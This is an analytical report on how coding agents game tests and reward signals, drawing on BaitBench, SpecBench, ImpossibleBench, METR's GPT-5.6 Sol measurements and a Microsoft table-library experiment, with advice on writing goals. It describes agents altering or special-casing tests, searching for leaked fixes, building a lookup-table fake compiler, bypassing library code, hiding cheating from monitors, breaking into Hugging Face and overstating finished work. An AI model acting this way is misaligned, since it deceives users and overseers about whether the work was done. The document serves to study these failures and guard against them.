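Other set-ups produce very different rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counted 57.1% of the runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Most jobs don't come with planted bait, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat on the shipping fix. Rates vary widely even for a single model. Rogero cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version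 of the MirrorCode benchmark. In Cursor's study, sealing off history and the web lowered the same model's score by less than one point.

### Whether cheating goes with success

*The Verification Horizon* is unusual in reporting whether each suspicious behaviour correlated with passing the tests. The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to read runs by its model Qwen-Turbo on bug-fixing tasks used for training. The team had already removed later version history from the projects and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, the model passed the tests in 60.0% of runs.

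| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Basing the patch on guesses about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searching elsewhere for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
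| Changing tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Retrieving the fix correlated clearly with success, and searching elsewhere for it correlated slightly. The other five behaviors correlated with failure. All the correlations were weak, ranging from −0.11 to +0.05. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its precautions had removed most of the advantage of the older tricks. But the low pass rates could also reflect harder tasks, since an agent that is already failing has more reason to tamper with the tests.

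The frequencies probably include a good deal of legitimate work. The paper's example of changing tests is an agent that added a test file to reproduce a bug, as a careful programmer would. Searching a project's history is also routine. The Qwen Team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible" and doesn't claim that each one is a hack.

### Agents cheat more when they are stuck

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied what agents do when there is no answer to find. The 20 tasks came from large open-source projects 
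including the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later history, blocked the internet and let the agents read files but not change them. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

Nearly all of them searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt stalled. Some looked for later versions of the code in the project's history or online. Some searched the project's internal storage for deleted versions. Others searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, and Gui rates this last kind of search as the most serious. One model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the copy of the code it came from. It searched the project's history, then the internet, then the rest of the disk before working on the task itself.

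The searches clustered on the hardest tasks. Gui measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varies between attempts, on the theory that a task the models sometimes solve is at the edge of their ability. Seven of the eight models searched while repairing LLVM's debugging output, where the variation was 1.025, and two searched while making a path in an editor plug-in configurable, where it was 0.698. None searched while correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice or adding a type label to an image format, two tasks with some of the lowest variation.

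Cheating also rose in all 13 models on Thaman's harder tasks. Gui's result is weaker evidence on its own. The paper doesn't give a correlation between difficulty and searching, and harder tasks take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to do something Gui counts. Gui also counts some ordinary work. One task is to repair a build system, and Gui acknowledges that looking at the installed software is part of the job.

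Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious in 19 of the 20 tasks, and the exception was that build-system repair. Gui concludes that the cheating reported in earlier Claude models has been fixed. This is hard to reconcile with Cursor's finding that the same model retrieved most of its successful fixes. However, Cursor ran the model at maximum effort and gave it web access on a public benchmark, so the answers were available. Cursor's instructions also differed, and Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. A goal command gives much the same instruction, so a user who sets a hard goal and leaves the agent unattended may be creating the conditions in which agents cheat most.

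### How training on test results could teach this

In reinforcement learning for code, the reward usually comes from running tests on the model's solution. One common method, which Hu and colleagues used, has the model attempt each problem several times, then adjusts the model according to how each attempt's reward compares with the average for that problem.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. Seven are honest and fail, and one passes by special-casing the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average score is 1/8. The cheating attempt scores 7/8 above average, and each honest attempt scores 1/8 below it. Training on these scores makes the cheat more likely and honest work on such problems less likely.

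On an easy problem, all eight attempts might pass, including one that cheats. Every attempt's score then equals the average, so the adjustment has no effect. A model trained this way would learn to cheat mainly on problems it can't solve honestly, which is roughly the pattern Gui and Thaman found. Gui gives a similar explanation, that models learned the searches in training environments that leaked the answers, but the study didn't test it.

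Hu and colleagues did run such training, on four open-weight models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They taught the models the three pytest tricks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training on documents that mentioned them, and then rewarded the models for passing under the exploitable test runner. In all four, the reported pass rate rose above the rate at which the programs worked. When the prompt described the tricks, the true rate stayed near zero while the reported rate climbed. Telling the models not to use the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. This set-up made cheating likely, because the models were small, the problems were hard and the researchers had supplied the idea, but it shows that rewarding test passes can be enough to make models routinely use a trick they know about.

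The closest evidence for a larger model is Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models built on the same base. After initial training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mostly from worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned only by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four families of task. As Thaman acknowledges, all of the later training differed between the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The two Claude 4.5 models, whose training also includes reinforcement learning, never cheated on the standard tasks. What a company rewards and penalises during reinforcement learning probably matters more than whether it uses reinforcement learning at all.

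The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that reads each run and reduces the reward for suspicious searches. On three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained without the monitor passed 68.8% of tasks on average, and the model trained with it passed 61.1%. Counting the runs that the monitor flagged as failures lowers those scores to 40.2% and 60.5%. The Qwen Team used the monitor both to penalise cheating and to count it afterwards, so the second model's score may include cheating that it learned to hide from the monitor.

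### What cheating does to a measurement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

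METR then had to decide what to do with the cheating runs, and the result depends almost entirely on that decision:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The first row is METR's usual method. It probably underestimates the model, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could in Cursor's study. The last row gives full credit for work that Sol didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

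Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

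### Whether abler models cheat more cleverly

Rogero wrote his report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He claims that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, and supports this with a chronology that ends with a cyberattack. Early systems stumbled on simple exploits. In a racing game, for example, a boat went round in circles collecting bonuses. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes working out which benchmark it was taking, then finding the answers online and decoding them. It managed this twice and failed 16 times.

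In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, says in the same report that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

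These cheats clearly take skill that a weak model lacks. But nobody has a scale for sophistication, so a list of striking incidents can't measure how much it has grown. Part of the trend may reflect changes in the agents' environments. The later agents had more tools, more time and often internet access, none of which the boat had. Developers have also blocked many of the simple cheats, so the ones that still work tend to be elaborate.

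Ability also doesn't determine whether a model will cheat. Hu and colleagues gave various models ten passing programs from a teammate they had trained to cheat, then asked each model to solve a new problem. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted the settings-file trick in 84.9% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%, though all four are capable of copying a settings file.

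Rogero acknowledges that the evidence on how often models cheat is mixed. In Cursor's study, sealing off the answers on SWE-bench Pro lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point and Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points, while GPT models generally showed smaller gaps. ImpossibleBench also found more cheating in more capable models, except for Claude, while SpecBench found less. MIRI's claim is plausible if it is about what more capable models can do when they cheat, but it doesn't help a user much in predicting which of two agents will cheat.

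## Passing every visible test without building what was asked

An agent can leave the tests alone, write no special cases and still deliver a program that doesn't work. Suppose the shop ships an order free if it comes to 50 or more after any discount. One visible test checks that an order of 50 ships free, and another checks that a 10% discount code brings an order of 60 down to 54. The agent writes both features and both tests pass. But its shipping code uses the price before the discount, so a customer who applies the discount to 52 worth of goods pays 46.80 and still gets free shipping. A reviewer who searched the diff for the cheats in the previous section wouldn't find any.

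### Testing features one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure on much bigger programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must write a complete program from a description. The programs range from a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution, to an operating system kernel, which takes about 110,000.

The agent gets a written specification, some starter code with empty functions, and a suite of visible tests, most of which exercise one feature each. Held-out tests then combine the same features. One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard query language. The visible tests check separately that the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might do all of that in a single query. The specification warns that people will use the program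 in such combinations. The score of interest is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with several other models. In each run, an outer program, such as Huntley's loop, called the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to work on next. Over roughly 2,000 runs, pass rates on the visible tests came close to 100% in most settings, but pass rates on the held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points whichever outer program controlled it.

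A bad program can also have a small gap. Some agents produced C compilers that didn't work at all. These compilers failed both test suites, so their gap was zero. The paper's definition counts a zero gap as no hacking, so the gap is useful only alongside the held-out score.

### Larger programs have larger gaps

The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution is under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose solution is over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in solution size.

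Their explanation is that features have more ways to interact in a larger program. When a program grows from 10 features to 20, a suite with one test per feature doubles in size, but the number of feature pairs rises from 45 to 190.

Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact awkwardly, and some large ones divide neatly into parts. The short and long tasks also differ in language, with most of the short ones in Python and all of the long ones in C or Go. The visible suites average 53 tests on short tasks and 54 on long ones, although the long reference programs have about nine times as much code. That is roughly ten tests per thousand lines for a short program and one for a long program. A team whose tests grow with its code might see a much smaller increase in the gap.

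### The database and the fake compiler

One agent's SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share information about the tables. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped them by department, the grouping code couldn't find the columns the join had added. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the score by nine points, but one or two odd tests can't explain a 65-point gap. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking.

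They describe a very different case in the C compiler task. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. Codex took the visible test programs, ran them through GCC, an established compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" computed a fingerprint of each program it received, looked it up in the table, and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

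Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program, AIDE, favours versions with high visible scores, so it discarded this compiler and selected the table, which Codex had also written. (Three of SpecBench's four authors also helped to write AIDE.)

The two compilers exactly fit Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, because the one that scored higher on the visible tests did worse on the held-out tests. The database's gap shows that one program is worse than its visible score indicates, but it doesn't show that the visible tests ranked that program above a better one.

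Zhao and colleagues classified the programs by how they failed and found that deliberate exploits like the table were rare. Far more programs had features that didn't work together or mishandled unusual inputs. Even a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points.

### A library that nothing used

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes a more surprising version of this failure. In an experiment at Microsoft, agents delivered software that behaved almost perfectly under test but often wasn't what they had been asked to build.

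The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts. Users can sort the table by a column, select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The original is written in React and the agents had to reproduce it in Angular, another framework for building web pages. The instructions asked for a reusable library that other programmers could put into their own applications, and explicitly not for a "monolithic" demo. The original's source code served as the specification, so the agents could look up any behaviour they were unsure about.

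The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser. A browser can't open a library by itself, so somebody has to write a demo page that uses it. The agent can write the sorting code directly into that page, and the tests will pass whether or not the library can sort anything. It's as if the shop's owner asked for a shipping calculator that both the website and the phone app could use, and the agent typed the rule into the website's checkout page.

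The two agents were GitHub's Copilot command-line tool running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool running GPT-5.5. Each did the job three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code, and the instructions said to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the instructions left out that warning and some other guidance, and said to stop when the tests passed and the agent had covered what the task required.

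Ma and colleagues then audited selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation in each library. They counted a feature as bypassed if the library contained working state for it but the demo page used its own copy, and as missing if the library had no such code.

| Agent | Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with bypassed or missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
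| Claude | Tests, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude | Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT | Tests, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | Tests, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Eleven of the 12 runs with access to the tests scored 221 or 222. The other never ran the tests, finished in about nine minutes, and delivered a real but incomplete library that scored 161. In seven of the 12 runs, the audit found features that the demo bypassed or the library lacked. Altogether, it found 12 bypassed features and eight missing ones.

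To check the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for a feature and reran the tests. For all 12 bypassed features the score stayed the same, so the tests had never run that code. When they did the same to three features that had passed the audit, some tests failed. For example, after they disabled column resizing in one of Claude's libraries, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed.

The worst delivery was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. GPT nonetheless listed standalone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing as finished in its closing message. An owner who read that message and the test results would have no reason to look further.

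The tests also helped. With them, four of Claude's six runs passed all 222 tests and had all four features in the library, and no run without the tests came close. But Claude's work was less careful even in those four runs. Without the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own per run and packaged the library for publication, but it did neither in any of the six runs with them.

The comparison with the no-test runs isn't quite fair. The researchers wrote the demo pages for those runs and connected them to the libraries, so an agent had no chance to bypass its own work. One of those libraries also had no code for moving around with the arrow keys, yet the audit lists it as having nothing missing. The 18 runs of one job are weak evidence of how common the problem is, which Ma and colleagues leave as an open question.

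### Gaming or inability

Both the database and the bypassed libraries count as gaming under this report's definition, since the check passed and the user didn't get what they asked for. The cause is disputed. If the agent could have built what was asked but aimed at the tests instead, a better goal or a better check should help. If it couldn't, the user needs a smaller job or a more capable agent.

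Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. They reason that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so an honest solution would pass both suites. I don't think that follows, and their own results give a reason to doubt it. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had larger gaps because they did worse on the held-out tests, a pattern that inability alone could also produce.

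A gap between visible and held-out pass rates can arise without any gaming. Suppose an agent revises its code until every visible test passes, and each feature then works in 95% of new situations. If a held-out test needs five features at once and their failures are independent, the code will pass 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, a gap of 23 points. For a weaker model whose features work 85% of the time, the pass rate is 0.85⁵ = 44% and the gap is 56 points. The gap also grows with the number of features in each test, which would fit the trend with program size.

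EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports this confusion in practice. The group built about 750 coding problems, each with an exploitable checker and a secure one, and used the difference between the two scores as a sign of hacking. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weaker checker missed. One small model, Qwen 3 4B, appeared to exploit a checker with too few tests only because its honest code mishandled unusual inputs.

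An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix has a similar problem. Agents tried to speed up 43 kernels (small programs for graphics chips). A result counted as hacking if the kernel ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a whole model, and 73.8% of the results met that definition. But if a kernel takes up 1% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only half a percent. Measurement noise could hide that saving, so an agent that did exactly what it was told could still be counted as hacking.

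Cursor found the opposite trend. When it sealed off the answers, the newer Opus 4.8's score fell far more than Opus 4.6's. That fits MIRI's claim about more capable models, while SpecBench seems to contradict it. The results probably differ because the two studies measure different things. More skill helps a model find leaked answers, which Cursor measured, but it also helps the model make features work together, which reduces the failures SpecBench measured.

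Researchers who study automated program repair call such failures overfitting, an older term that doesn't imply intent. Smith, Barr and colleagues wrote in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) that a patch overfits when it fits the tests used to produce it but isn't correct in general. They judged patches with a second, independent test suite and found that novice programmers also overfit, and that the repair tools did no worse than the novices. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that overfitting patches inflated the success rates of coding systems by 6.2 percentage points on average. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is unavoidable when tests are the only specification, because they specify only part of what the program should do.

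Overfitting also covers cases between trickery and inability, where the agent could do the work but stops when the tests pass. The agents could read in SpecBench's specification that they should expect combined features, and nothing prevented them from trying a combined query themselves. In one run of the Microsoft experiment, Claude considered testing its library in a browser but decided, as a hurried human programmer might well do, that its existing tests were enough. That run missed 33 of the 222 behaviours.

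Inability is a weaker explanation for the Microsoft results, because the same agents built usable libraries when they had no tests to run, and access to tests can't have made them less capable. In one run, GPT wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and it later left three features out of the library. Such remarks aren't conclusive, though, because in another run Claude planned to find out the minimum that the tests required but still put all four features in the library.

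Ma and colleagues deny that their agents cheated, arguing that the tests were accurate and the agents couldn't read them. But they later call writing the behaviour into the demo an integrity failure, "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy", and they think the agents' remarks fit that explanation better than incompetence. Their denial holds only if cheating means exploiting a faulty test. Each of the 222 tests was accurate, but the suite as a whole couldn't detect whether the library was in use, which was the main requirement in the instructions.

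GPT's case is less clear than Claude's. None of GPT's runs produced both a complete library and a near-perfect score, so perhaps it couldn't manage both. Long runs might also make an agent lose track of the original request. Claude's runs lasted 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and between 65 minutes and more than three and a half hours with them.

### Evidence that would separate them

Disabling the library code showed that the tests never used it, but not whether it worked. Connecting the demo pages to the libraries they bypassed and rerunning the tests would help settle this. If the tests passed, GPT had built what the instructions asked for but failed to use it. If they failed, GPT may have written a second copy because it couldn't get the first one working.

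For SpecBench, the researchers could tell the agent to make features work in combination and see whether it can. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. The database's average gap fell from 35 points to 9, the C compiler's rose by 25, and several others barely changed, which suggests that the cause differs from task to task. In such an experiment, the held-out score is a better measure than the gap, because harder visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score, even if the program is no better.

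*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) instead took information away. When models used generated tests to improve their patches, 14 of 22 patches in one set failed the hidden tests. The researchers concealed the generated tests and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches passed the generated tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden tests too, and overfitting remained common. If the models had mainly been fitting their code to details in the tests, hiding those details should have helped more.

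Warning an agent not to game the tests is another useful experiment, because the warning shouldn't make the agent more capable. In the Microsoft study, two of the six runs with the warning had bypassed or missing features, compared with five of the six without it. That suggests gaming rather than a lack of ability, but a difference of that size could easily be chance, and the instructions differed in other ways. In the kernel study, the researchers asked models to review their own work for signs of hacking whenever the score improved. The rate of apparent hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels, but it rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of ten optimisation problems.

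Someone has to check that the held-out tests are fair before blaming the agent for failing them. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of its hidden tests check for details that aren't in the instructions, so a correct solution can fail them. SpecBench guards against impossible tests by providing a reference solution that passes every test. But the people who wrote that solution may have made the same unstated assumptions as the people who wrote the tests.

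Pass rates can't replace reading the code. The fake compiler and the broken database both scored far better on the visible tests than on the held-out ones, and only their source code shows that one agent stored the answers and the other wrote a database whose parts didn't fit together. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) likewise found that held-out tests added little to a model's reading of the code when the hacking was unambiguous. The database is harder to judge because its code doesn't show whether the agent tried and failed to make the parts work together or never tried.

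## Writing the goal

Some jobs need their steps written down because the order of the steps keeps the work safe. Suppose the shop is moving its order history to a new database. A careful engineer makes a backup, restores it to prove it works, copies the orders, compares the two sets, switches the website over, and waits a week before deleting the old database. An agent with the goal "every order is in the new database and the old one is gone" might delete the old one within the hour. A check on the final state won't reveal the skipped steps if the copy was good, and will catch a bad copy only after the orders are lost.

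Moving to a new API, a goal Anthropic suggests, is safer than charging a customer's card or emailing the whole mailing list. Version control keeps the earlier code, so the owner can undo a bad attempt, but nobody can undo the charge or the email. Dictating the steps also makes sense when the user wants to judge the method before any results exist, which was the argument for supervising the process.

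An outcome goal suits a job where a machine can check the result and nobody knows in advance how to reach it. Many jobs combine this kind of work with work that an outcome goal doesn't suit. For example, the shop's owner could set a goal for the copying script, such as passing a full comparison on a spare copy of the database, and delete the old database herself.

### What "p95 below 120 ms" leaves open

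OpenAI's running example, "reduce p95 checkout latency below 120 ms", is a good candidate for a goal, but an agent could game it in many ways.

To find the p95 of 1,000 checkouts, put their times in order from fastest to slowest and take the 950th. The 50 slower ones don't affect the figure, however long they take. Suppose 940 checkouts take 100 ms and the other 60, which have large baskets, take 400 ms. The 950th is one of the slow ones, so the p95 is 400 ms. If an agent gets just ten of those 60 down to 100 ms, the p95 drops to 100 ms, but the other 50 customers wait as long as before.

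The agent can get the same figure without speeding anything up. If it makes the benchmark send 200 extra requests that do nothing, the 60 slow requests become exactly 5% of the 1,200 total, and the p95 is again 100.

There are plenty of other ways to satisfy the bare sentence without helping a customer. The agent could:

- shrink the benchmark's sample baskets, or start its timer late
- rerun the benchmark until a lucky run comes in below 120
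- store the right answers for the benchmark's baskets
- reply "order received" at once and charge the card afterwards, so the customer still waits to learn whether the order went through
- cut off every request at 119 ms and return an error
- skip the fraud check, or use an out-of-date copy of the prices

Some of these shortcuts are sound engineering in other circumstances. Many shops reply early and finish the work later, and keeping a copy of the prices is fine if they change once a year. The agent can't tell which ones the owner would accept unless she tells it.

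### Adding one clause at a time

OpenAI recommends that a goal define six things: the outcome, the verification surface, the constraints, the boundaries, the iteration policy and the blocked stop condition. Its stronger version of the latency goal covers all six in a short paragraph. The version below is stricter in a few places.

The outcome is what must be true at the end. "Checkout latency" doesn't settle when a checkout has finished, so the first clause has to:

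> The service returns the final result (order paid or card declined) within 120 ms for 95% of checkout requests. A request that times out or ends in an error counts as taking longer than 120 ms.

An early "order received" no longer helps, because it isn't the final result. Cutting off slow requests doesn't help either.

The verification surface is OpenAI's term for the test, benchmark or other evidence that proves the outcome:

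> Measure this with `bench/checkout`, unmodified, at 1,000 requests per run. After your last edit, run it three times. All three runs must meet the target. Report every run you made, including earlier ones.

This rules out padding the benchmark, and it makes luck less useful. If the true p95 is 120, each run has a 50% chance of passing. Ten runs will include at least one pass 99.9% of the time, but three runs will all pass only 12.5% of the time. The agent could still repeat the set of three until it succeeds and leave the failures out of its report. More wording won't prevent that, so someone other than the agent has to run the benchmark at the end.

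This clause also doesn't rule out stored answers, since they pass an unmodified benchmark every time. The owner could explicitly forbid them, but to catch them she needs a second set of baskets that the agent hasn't seen.

Constraints cover what must not get worse along the way:

> The full correctness suite passes. The p99 is no higher than it was at the start. Every order still goes through the stock check and the fraud check, at current prices.

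The p99 is the time within which 99% of requests finish, so the agent can no longer speed up requests for most customers by making the large baskets much slower. The slowest 1% of requests remain unprotected. The sentence about fraud may also give little protection, because test suites often replace an outside fraud service with a stand-in that approves everything, so the tests still pass if the agent removes the call. A test that counts the calls would catch this. A list of constraints covers only what its author remembered, and this one omits the customer's receipt.

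Boundaries limit what the agent may touch. OpenAI's version tells Codex to "use only the checkout service, benchmark fixtures, and related tests". Fixtures are the benchmark's sample data, and "use" could mean reading them or editing them. On the second reading, an agent could shrink every basket and stay within its boundaries. It is safer to separate the two:

> Edit only files in `services/checkout`. You may read the rest of the project, but don't change the benchmark, its data, any existing test or the server's size.

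The server's size is included because renting a bigger machine would help customers, but at a price the owner hasn't agreed to. File permissions can enforce most of the other restrictions more reliably than a sentence in the goal can.

The iteration policy is how the agent should choose its next attempt:

> After each attempt, write in `latency-log.md` what you changed, what every run measured and what you'll try next. Undo changes that didn't help.

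This clause prevents few shortcuts, but it keeps failed experiments out of the final code. It also leaves a log that outlasts the agent's context window, and a reviewer can search that log for discarded runs. The agent writes the log itself, so a reviewer should compare it with the harness's record of commands.

The blocked stop condition is what the agent should do when it can't succeed:

> If the benchmark can't run, or you find no honest way to reach 120 ms within these limits, stop. Report the lowest p95 you reached, what you tried and what you would need from me.

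Suppose every checkout has to wait for a payment company whose own p95 is 130 ms. Then no honest edit to the checkout service can meet the goal, and an agent told to continue until it does can finish only by cheating. With this clause, the agent can instead report that it reached 135 ms and that the remaining delay comes from the payment company.

Anthropic's shorter list for Claude Code has one measurable end state, a stated check and the constraints that matter. These match the first three of OpenAI's six, and a user can include boundaries in the constraints. The model that judges the goal after each turn can clear it by declaring it impossible, which partly covers the blocked case. That model reads only the conversation and doesn't run commands or open files, so it can't tell whether the agent left the benchmark alone unless the evidence appears there. For Claude Code, the latency goal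 therefore needs one more sentence asking the agent to print the benchmark's output and Git's list of changed files before it finishes. The whole goal would still use only about a third of the 4,000 characters Anthropic allows.

### ImpossibleBench

Several of those clauses are only requests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents comply with such requests when complying means failing the tests. They altered the tests in ordinary coding tasks so that no correct program could pass.

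They altered the tests in two ways. In the one-off version, they changed a single expected answer. For example, one task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. For one range the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so the same call had to return both 2 and 3. The instructions gave the written specification priority over the tests, so an agent could pass the altered tests only by disobeying the instructions.

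The benchmark has 103 hard single-function problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug fixes in real projects from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the bug fixes, the researchers threw out any altered test that the real fix or an empty patch could pass. They ran no such check on the LiveCodeBench problems, which lack standard solutions. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed.

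Even under the researchers' strictest instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off bug fixes. On the conflicting bug fixes, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. Models cheated much less on the single-function problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off version.

Some of the one-off passes may be defensible, because a test in a working project is often more up to date than the written description, and a programmer might reasonably follow the test. This doesn't excuse passes on the conflicting version, since no sensible program returns two different answers for the same input. GPT-5 passed some of these tests by returning an object that counts as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once counted the calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call.

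Zhong and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered by trying four prompts on the conflicting single-function problems. All four forbade changes to the tests, in capital letters. The loosest asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and another dropped the request to pass them. A stricter one asked the agent to look for flawed tests and to put correctness ahead of passing. The strictest told the agent that if a test contradicted the specification, it should stop and explain instead of shaping its code to fit the test.

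GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under both of the looser prompts, so deleting the order to pass the tests wasn't enough. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, unaltered problems.

I think the fall to 1% is close to the best that wording can do. The strict prompt describes the exact trap the researchers had set, but someone writing a latency goal doesn't know which trap the agent will meet. On the conflicting bug fixes, which are much more like real work, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. With 349 tasks, the drop for Opus 4.1 could easily be chance.

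Permission to stop did far more to reduce cheating by the OpenAI models. The strictest prompt contained an order to stop, but the harness kept returning failed submissions and required the agent to continue for a fixed number of turns. The researchers then gave agents a phrase that would request human intervention and end the run at once. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting bug fixes fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less. Scores on the unaltered tasks dropped a little, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved.

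The blocked stop condition has the best experimental support of OpenAI's six parts, provided that the harness lets the agent stop. A goal command sends the agent back to work after every turn, which is close to the arrangement that produced the 54%. In Codex, the model can't pause or clear a goal, but a turn in which it calls no tools suppresses the next automatic continuation, so an agent that only writes a report does stop. To stop early in Claude Code, the agent has to get the judging model to classify the goal as impossible, or go several turns without using a tool.

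Repeated feedback had a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the models' average cheating rate on the conflicting bug fixes from 33% to 38%, and their average pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%.

In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on bug fixes that were easy before they were altered, which seems to contradict Gui and Thaman's finding of more cheating on harder tasks. But every altered task is impossible, so an agent that understands the code quickly has more time left to find a way around the test.

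### Newer models

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025 or earlier. AI companies now run similar tests themselves and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary, gives these rates from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Impossible tasks | Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
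|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
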